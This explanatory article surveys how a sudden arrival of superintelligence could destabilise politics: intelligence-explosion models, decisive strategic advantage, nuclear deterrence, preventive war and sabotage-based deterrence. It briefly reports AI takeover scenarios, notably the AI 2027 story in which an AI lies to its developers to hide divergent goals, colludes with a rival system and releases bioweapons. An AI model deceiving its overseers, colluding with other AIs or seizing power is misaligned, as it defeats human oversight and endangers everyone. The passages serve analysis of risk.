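# Political and economic instability after a sudden arrival of superintelligence

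## What a sudden arrival of superintelligence would change

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether and when anybody will. If such systems appeared within months or a few years, states, companies and individuals might compete for lasting power before laws, alliances and markets could adjust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that international relations scholars have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which works only within a specific domain, and have paid little attention to machines much smarter than people.

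Superintelligence is usually expected to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few writers maintain that AGI already exists. Rendall and colleagues report that the 2,778 experts surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that estimated dates have since moved closer. The step from AGI to superintelligence might take decades. It might also be short, mainly because AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress. The transition period is the months or years between the first superintelligent systems and a new stable distribution of power. Most fears about instability concern what people would do during this period.

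### How AI could speed up its own development

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how superintelligence could arrive suddenly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The present-day version starts with less capable machines. A company uses its AI systems for part of its AI research, such as writing training code or searching for more efficient algorithms. With that help, the company can build the next model sooner, or build a more capable one for the same money. It then gives the new model a larger share of the research, including tasks at which the old one failed, and the following model comes sooner again. A similar loop could occur in hardware, with AI improving the design of chips or the factories that make them.

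Feedback of this kind is common and usually dies out quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers time, including Xerox's own engineers, so it must have sped up work on the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. AI research could follow the same pattern. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, and the gains keep shrinking, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times in a row. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that it generally has, and on that basis the paper puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly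 even.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expresses the condition mathematically, starting from an equation common in economics, dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant and r is how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability approaches infinity at a finite date. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so capability keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

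The value of r depends on two frictions that slow research, both of which appear in a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, which the model expresses with an exponent λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, at a rate β. If AI does all the research, the research workforce is the stock of computing power multiplied by A, which measures how efficiently AI uses that power. If the stock stays fixed, r equals 1 + λ − β. The loop accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from a growing workforce outweighs the growing scarcity of ideas. This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubling condition in another form.

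Ord thinks the equation makes the most extreme outcome look too easy to reach, because it treats improvement as continuous. Developers go round the loop in steps, and he calls the time each step takes the generation time. However large the gain per step, a finite number of steps produces a finite gain. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a toy model from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. If AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real generation times surely have a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better way of training a large model takes months to develop, and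 a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would go through three phases. It would speed up while AI takes over the research and shortens the time between generations, settle into a fast exponential once that time stops falling, and flatten as it nears a ceiling. The algorithms, chips or available data might set that ceiling long before growth reaches any limit on intelligence itself.

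A government would struggle to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Runaway growth depends on returns over its whole course, so a year of strong or weak returns reveals little about whether growth will run away. Close to the threshold, tiny differences decide the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are still rough. Faster AI progress could also cause trouble for a government without runaway growth. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress each year. A rival three months behind would then trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

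### The feedback loop in late 2026

AI systems already take part in AI research. Ord's early examples are narrow. AI systems found better optimisation methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026 they were helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them step by step. Rendall and colleagues say the role of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

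Tests of the relevant skills support the same conclusion. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best systems matched human experts on machine-learning optimisation problems with a time limit of about four hours, and that the length of machine-learning task that leading systems could generally finish was doubling roughly every seven months. By August 2026 the tests themselves limited what could be measured. The evaluation group METR, which publishes the best-known measure of this kind, uses tasks that take a person up to 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR rules out estimates beyond that length. He also warns that the measure does not gauge general intelligence, because a system could finish every such task without error and still be unable to keep learning from experience or to have an original idea.

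Whether the loop could sustain itself is a further question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which commentators often conflate. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs return as its inputs, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which AI speeds up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Even full automation of AI research might not produce it, because the automated researchers could run into steeply diminishing returns. The test results are far from settling this. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computing power behind notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and progress made alongside that growth is weak evidence of what AI could achieve without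 it.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI's work on improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he considered one credible. He also thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger argument concerns technology in general and does not need a runaway loop. It starts from how much thinking AI systems can do. At a given level of ability, developers have been getting about ten times as much work out of the same computing power each year, and they have been increasing the computing power for running models about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let the number of AI "researchers" grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent. This difference has little effect while AI contributes little to science. But MacAskill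 and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to match human research effort within two decades, and quite possibly much sooner. AI would then account for nearly all further growth in research effort.

By one estimate, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. A conservative scenario assumes no further growth in the computing power behind training runs and no software feedback loop, and in it AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That is about a thousand times what would be needed even if the requirement were raised to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories, materials and slow experiments.

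The margin is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how far thinking can replace physical experiments. Drug trials can't be rushed, and particle physics needs expensive machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slower fields, and that so much thinking would make each experiment far better designed. In a footnote, they also consider a harsher assumption, that the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort would then yield only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up they need, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, while other writers doubt that change would come anywhere near so fast.

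Industrial growth would probably speed up next. Human labour has always limited how quickly factories could multiply. If robots could do skilled manual work, factories could build more factories, and at current construction speeds output might double every few years or even every few months.

### Decisions that outrun institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such a pace would mean for politics by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. In their timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

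The trouble would come from the parts of society that do not speed up, since if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. If a century of developments took place in a decade, people would still think, argue and learn at their old pace, as if they lived through that century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Many procedures also run on fixed calendars. The US drug regulator has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have held up a COVID vaccine in 2020. At ten times the speed, those 15 days would contain five months of developments. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political terms last several years. Better AI advisers would help if officials were allowed to use them and willing to believe them.

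Slow decisions matter less when people can correct them later, so much of the argument concerns choices that are hard to reverse. A group that seized a country with the help of moderately capable AI would also control the superintelligence that came afterwards, so nobody else could use it to restore the old order. Rivals can agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but they may lose that chance once they find out, because the winner has much less reason to sign. Early rules can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years.

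### Who would compete, and for what

States have the most obvious stake, because superintelligence might change the military balance. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that it could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so remove the nuclear deterrent that has protected the major powers from one another. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. If he is wrong, the leading state might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

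The most immediate gain for AI companies would be income. If machines did most of the work, most earnings would go to the owners of capital and land. A leading AI company could use its head start to buy sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulation in its favour before others understood the stakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the possibility of a company building its own robotic army.

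Factions inside a state could try to seize power. Even dictators have so far depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or change sides. A president, a group of officers or a few insiders at an AI company could try to replace those people with machines that obey. Small groups outside government might turn to extortion, for example by threatening to release an engineered pathogen. AI systems whose goals differed from those of their makers might also prefer a world in which they were in control.

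Some of the largest gains would come from resources that nobody yet owns, on the high seas and especially in space, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as a precedent. It expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land after several political collapses. The first country or company to use resources in space could grow far more powerful than its rivals without attacking any of them.

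Writers disagree about which of these contests would matter most. Some expect one state or alliance to dominate, and others expect its rivals to attack before it can. Still others focus on seizures of power inside states, a scramble among many actors, or the politics of mass unemployment, and some think institutions would have time to adapt. Several of these views could be right at once. For example, a country might pull ahead of its rivals while a faction captured its government, and fear of either development could start a war.

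## The case that one state or alliance would dominate

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that a single actor could end up in charge. Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. Such a project would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world completely. It might never use that ability, but if it did, the result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making body strong enough to solve every major coordination problem. A world government or a worldwide dictatorship would qualify.

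### How large a lead would have to be

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. As Katja Grace (2014) summarises the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, a project gains a decisive advantage when its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's, and a faster takeoff turns the same head start into a bigger gap in capability.

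A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that AI capability doubles ten times during the takeoff, to about a thousand times its starting level, and that the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, each doubling takes three years, and the leader's systems are only about 12 per cent more capable than the rival's. If it lasts six months, the leader finishes just as the rival starts, with systems a thousand times more capable. Acceleration also widens the gap. In a takeoff that lasts one year at a steady pace, the leader finishes 32 times ahead. If the first doubling takes six months and the other nine fit into the next six, the leader finishes 512 times ahead, because the rival has doubled only once by then. Nobody knows how such multiples would translate into military or political power, so the calculation can't show how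 large a lead would be decisive.

In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on speed, reports that he thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Leads among AI companies now look shorter than those in his examples. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, describes a few companies competing for first place at the start of 2026 and presents a scenario in which two American rivals trail the leader by only a month. But a close race among American companies is little evidence of the size of the gap between the United States and China, and a state could dominate without any one of its companies doing so.

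The leader also needs enough time to act. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model this for competing AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to states. The leader is left without a rival if AT < LT + DT, where AT is the time it needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, LT is the rival's lag, and DT is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the units are days, a single winner is almost certain with an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent.

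The length of the takeoff drops out of this inequality because both sides go through it. The model differs from Bostrom's account mostly in how it represents the effect of a fast takeoff. A leader whose systems were far more capable than its rival's could presumably attack sooner, so in the model a fast takeoff would shorten the attack time. A more serious limitation is that the model's rival begins to build its defence only after its own takeoff, whereas states with nuclear weapons built their defence decades ago.

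### Dominance after a slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubts that a small group could gain such a lead. In a contribution to Grace's summary, he points out that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection is much weaker for a great power. By the same arithmetic, a country with a quarter of the world's output would match everyone else combined if it tripled its productivity.

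The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could dominate even if Christiano was right about the pace of change. He assumed a "soft" takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Over the past three centuries, he thought, a state thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could have shot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should give the same advantage. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 per cent or more.

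Kokotajlo then explained how anyone could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it innovates a little faster than any single rival and adds to its secrets. He expected secrets to last long enough because leaks and espionage depend on people and would not speed up tenfold. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

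A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then becomes ten times faster but the leader still has only 90 secret ideas, the rival needs less than four months to catch up. To keep its three-year lead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

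Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the time gap shrinks dramatically. Public research would have the same effect if it supplied, say, 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

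His revised view is nearly the opposite of his original one. He now thinks that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely anyone is to dominate. He still thought dominance probable if a single corporation did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also reports, with some surprise, that Christiano agreed a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal to this argument, because a government that made most of its country's AI research secret would deprive its rivals of much of the shared progress that helps them keep up.

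### The military case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead was in the Gulf War of 1991, his main comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's lead of twenty to thirty years in guided munitions, sensors, stealth and tank sights.

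Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into a decade, so a lead of two or three years would amount to one of twenty or thirty. He argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. The leading side might not need new industries at first. It could use superhuman hacking to shut down an opposing military, or send small swarms of drones to threaten the opponent's leaders. Later, robot factories would produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

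The Gulf War shows what a lead in deployed weapons can do. James Fearon stresses that a lead in research is different in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. AI might come up with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to set up factories and production lines, and officers would have to work out how to use the weapon. Those steps involve thousands of decisions, often among organisations with different goals. Until robots could do most of this work, a two-year lead in AI might produce a much shorter lead on the battlefield. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show whether a technological lead can overcome them.

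### What a leader might do with its advantage

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) mentions two of the harshest options for a state that could disarm all its rivals. The state could demand tribute from other countries on pain of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. Coercion would usually be easier than conquest, since the state would not have to occupy or govern anyone.

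Aschenbrenner would prefer the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it became clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on who could build the most dangerous systems. He expects them to agree because they would know that they could not win. Kokotajlo imagined a similar outcome, in which a company or government that had kept its AI under control might refuse to take over the world but help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

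The United States had a brief monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easily outvoted. The offer looked to him like a way to make American dominance permanent. Other states could be just as suspicious of an offer from a state with superintelligence, however generous its terms.

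Bostrom thinks human leaders often hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI system. People hesitate to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, and a government may likewise hesitate to start a war it would probably win. An AI system with different attitudes to risk might take the gamble. He therefore considers a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

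This possibility shapes *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others. A fictional American company called OpenBrain has built an AI that does most of its research, and China is only a few months behind. The company's researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them, apparently to hide that its goals differ from theirs. The story then splits depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using it or returns to a less capable model, a decision made by people who would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

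In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Both countries build up large arsenals of advanced weapons, and in 2029 they reach an apparent peace agreement that is really a deal between their superintelligent systems. In 2030 the successor that those systems designed together releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. America keeps its lead for most of this story, but no American ends up in control. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down the deceptive system and builds more transparent ones, while the government gives it the computing power of American companies that have fallen behind. Countries eventually join a highly federalised world government, with the United States holding the real power.

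The two endings aren't equally strong as forecasts. The authors say that they aimed at predictive accuracy and recommend neither ending, but that the second, the slowdown ending, was harder to write because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. It shows one way the United States could become dominant, but gives little reason to think this is likely.

### The case for a democratic lead

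Aschenbrenner argues that if one actor is going to dominate, the United States and its democratic allies should make sure it is them. Coups, revolts and lost wars have ended past dictatorships, but a dictator whose robot police and soldiers always obeyed, and whose AI systems could detect disloyalty in every citizen, might never lose power. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and he wants people to be able to experiment, disagree and correct their mistakes.

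Aschenbrenner also wants a large lead for safety. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a leader only two months ahead could hardly stop at all, because its rival might overtake it. He thinks a treaty would not solve this problem because it would be too easy to break. Cold War arms control was stable partly because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A secret AI project, however, could gain a decisive advantage by getting a few months ahead. He therefore thinks an enforced regime backed by American power, like the one for nuclear weapons, may be the only way to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading.

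This is a serious argument, particularly if the realistic alternative is a dictatorship with the same power. But it relies on democratic institutions to restrain a government that no longer needs to fear anyone. Fearon remarks that if AI conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them. Other countries would also have to believe the promise not to interfere.

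The argument for racing weakens further if dominance is unattainable. A country that came second would then lose influence and income, perhaps a great deal of both, but it could still defend its independence. Uncertainty about whether dominance is attainable is one reason to prepare for more than one result. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, and does not offer a plan for winning the race.

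### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. The leading state or alliance would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, stop the remaining ones from reaching their targets, or prevent anyone from ordering a launch. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years would make this possible. Better sensors could locate mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could get behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Goldstein and Salib add that AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

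To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its weapons at once. Suppose the rival has 100 targets, made up of submarines, launchers and hidden weapons stores, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the attacker would need roughly a 99.99 per cent chance against each target. Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, but a single warhead that got through could destroy a city.

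Fearon doubts anyone could even estimate these percentages. The attack would depend on thousands of pieces of equipment and software working together for the first time, and no country can test that under real conditions. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but they would still rest on assumptions nobody could check. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer the laws of physics allow.

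The rival would also take countermeasures. It could deploy many decoys and keep its bombers in the air. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim. Missile defence would encourage other means of delivery, such as hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, nuclear-powered torpedoes like Russia's Poseidon, or small devices smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance. To guard against hacking, a state could cut its command systems off from outside networks and check orders against printed tables of random codes. An attacker that broke into those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

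Many of these measures need no advanced AI, so Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to hold even if only one side has AGI. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

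Some countermeasures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib, who are unsure whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, suggest that frightened governments might let more people launch nuclear weapons, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Governments might also build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent.

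Supporters of the dominance view can reply that a superintelligence might find methods that nobody now foresees. Aschenbrenner mentions a possible way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Fearon objects that if people may assume any capability consistent with physics, they can always assume one that defeats a given countermeasure, and the discussion stops being useful for policy. He proposes some limits. For example, even a superintelligence could not predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people in charge of its nuclear arsenal.

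Fearon's limits exclude certain feats of prediction but allow a great many inventions, though this is not evidence that any particular one will arrive. Much would depend on how quickly each side could act. Printed codes and decoys might take months to introduce, while new submarines take years, so a very fast takeoff would leave the rival with its existing forces and the quickest fixes. The leader would have to build its sensors, drones and interceptors in the same period, probably in enormous numbers. A method that worked through software or persuasion would avoid this delay, which makes it more worrying than Aschenbrenner's swarms of drones.

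Even if nuclear deterrence held, one state could dominate much of the world outside the territory of its nuclear-armed rivals. Goldstein and Salib expect an AI superpower to win proxy wars, because a country's nuclear threats are hard to believe when its own survival is not at stake. They think that if America lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. Fearon is less sure that the leader would win easily. He guesses that once several states had the technology, better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and they would be the most exposed.

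## The case that rivals would attack before a leader pulled ahead

A government that expected a rival to dominate it might start a preventive war, attacking while it still had a chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought such wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The theory behind such wars predates the debate about AI and applies to any large shift in power.

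### How a coming shift in power can cause a war

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* asked why states fight, given that war destroys lives and wealth. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on something like the division of land or influence that a war would produce. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. They may misjudge each other's strength, since each has secrets and reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced many kinds of war to commitment problems, particularly those created by large, rapid shifts in power.

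Suppose states A and B are dividing a lasting prize, such as influence over a region. The prize is worth 10 a year, and both states value next year's benefit at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole prize is worth 100. A war would do 10 worth of damage to each side and give the winner the whole prize for good. If they fight today, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Together they would get 80 from fighting and 100 from peace, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

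Now suppose B is growing stronger, and A's chance of winning will fall to 45 per cent next year. A war next year would be worth 35 to A. B can offer at most the whole of this year's share, which is 10, so waiting can be worth up to 10 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5 to A. This is more than the 40 A would get by attacking now, so peace holds. But if A's chance will fall to 10 per cent, a war next year would be worth nothing to A. Waiting is then worth at most 10, so A attacks now.

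B would rather give up part of the prize than be attacked. It could promise A 45 per cent for ever, which would leave both of them better off than a war. But A knows that next year B will be able to take nearly everything, so it can't rely on the promise. The example assumes that B, once it is stronger, concedes only what A could get by fighting. If a treaty, an inspector or B's own institutions could hold B to a more generous promise, A would have less reason to attack.

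Whether A attacks depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. A attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 50 per cent to below about 43 per cent within a year. But if the chance falls to 10 per cent over five years, passing through 44, 37, 29 and 20 per cent, A never gains by attacking, because B can compensate A for each year's loss with that year's share. In this theory, an intelligence explosion is dangerous because it could complete the shift before the two sides could make more than one such bargain.

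A would also fight only if the expected damage were low enough. If war did more than 40 in damage to each side, A would do better to take this year's 10 and then give in. Nuclear weapons increase the damage, but a government that expected to lose its independence might also value the prize far more.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the logic of preventive war to argue against such proposals. According to the paper, the case for racing to superintelligence must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper examines what else would be true if both assumptions held, without defending either.

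If both assumptions held, China and Russia could foresee the outcome as clearly as the United States. An American project would threaten to nullify their nuclear deterrents. They would have to act before the project succeeded, since by assumption nothing could deter its owner afterwards. The obvious targets would be data centres and the factories that make advanced chips.

Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without risking an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might believe that they could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States might lose it. This last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a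 comfortable American lead for the sake of safety, because China would see from such a lead that it could not catch up.

The rivals would still risk American nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale war would be as bad for the attacker as the dominance it feared. They think the attacker might instead gamble that a limited strike, by cyberattack, with conventional missiles or even with small nuclear weapons, would not lead to full-scale war. Such a strike would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead. They suggest that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it would seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. All of this depends on how an American president would respond to an attack on data centres, which a foreign government could only guess.

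Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. They believe the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the winner would face two further dangers. It could lose control of its own system, or the people who controlled the system could overthrow constitutional government. If they are right, a reliable way to check that nobody is racing would remove most of the reason to race. But a government confident that it could win and keep control might well prefer victory to restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

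The argument also depends on its first assumption, that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence. If deterrence would survive, as Fearon expects, China has no need to bomb anything. But governments' beliefs matter more here than the truth. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Misjudging who is ahead

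Fearon's other cause of war, conflicting estimates of who would win, needs no shift in power. If A and B in the example each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 60, and no division of a prize worth 100 can give both that much. The costs of war leave room for a deal as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120 per cent. Above that, no division would be acceptable to both sides.

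AI could lead rivals to badly misjudge each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles and aircraft, and that the tests for it are imprecise and often wrong. Cyberattacks add to the problem because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and the rival could not reveal this without exposing the break-in. Both could then expect to win. In a crisis, leaders would also have to work quickly through large amounts of AI-generated information, some of it perhaps forged by a third party.

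Better information would therefore prevent some wars, but it could cause others. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An inspection would ease tensions if it corrected an exaggerated fear, but if it confirmed a real lead, the weaker side would learn that its time was running out. So contributors to Kreps and colleagues debate whether the ambiguous years before AGI or the race itself would be more dangerous.

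### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to manage these fears. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They believe something close to this already exists, because no great power would stand by while another gained a lead it couldn't close. They also recommend that governments make the arrangement more orderly.

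Under the proposal, roughly, each state would spy on the other's AI projects and announce what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. If a rival went ahead anyway, the state would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It could then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to back down at every step. If it expected to lose its project in the end, it would have little reason to begin, and the two countries would advance together at a slower pace. In the bargaining example, A would use sabotage to stop B from rising, which is much less destructive than a war over everything.

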